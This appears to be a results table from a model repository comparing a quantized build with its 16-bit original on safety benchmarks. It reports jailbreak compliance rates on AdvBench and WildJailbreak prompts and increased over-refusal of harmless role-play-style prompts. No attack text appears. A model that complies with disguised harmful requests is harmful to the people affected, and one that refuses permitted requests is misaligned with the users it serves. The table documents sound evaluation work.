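| Comparison | The 16-bit original and a Q8_0 build, both in the same llama.cpp release, with identical input tokens and a 16-bit cache. |
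| Settings | English, single-turn, temperature 0, default system prompt, limit of 512 tokens. |
| Labels | A judge model labelled every reply. Two people checked all pairs whose labels differed and 100 of the other pairs from each prompt set, without knowing which build wrote which reply. |
| Plain harmful requests | 520 AdvBench prompts. Compliance rose from 1.9% to 2.7%, a shift of +0.8 points (95% interval −0.4 to +2.0). Equivalent within 2 points. |
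| Disguised harmful requests | 600 WildJailbreak prompts. Compliance rose from 33.0% to 34.5%, a shift of +1.5 points (−1.6 to +4.6). Equivalent within 5 points. |
| 8-bit control | On the same 600 prompts, the Q8_0 build shifted by +0.3 points (−2.0 to +2.6). |
| Over-refusal, plain wording | 250 safe XSTest prompts. Refusal rose from 12.0% to 14.8%, a shift of +2.8 points (−1.3 to +6.9). Not enough data to establish equivalence. |
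| Over-refusal, jailbreak style | 210 harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Refusal rose from 10.0% to 15.7%, a shift of +5.7 points (+1.2 to +10.2). Not significant after correction for four comparisons (p = 0.09), but a real increase is plausible. |
| Broken replies | None in 200 everyday requests. A true rate of up to about 1.5% remains possible. |
| Summary for users | In these English tests, the build complied with harmful requests about as often as the original. It may refuse more harmless requests written as role-play or other elaborate prompts. |
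| Published data | Prompt identifiers, labels and test script. Replies to harmful prompts withheld. |
| Not tested | Other languages, long conversations, tool use, higher temperatures, other system prompts, compressed caches, fine-tuned versions, and every other file in this repository. |
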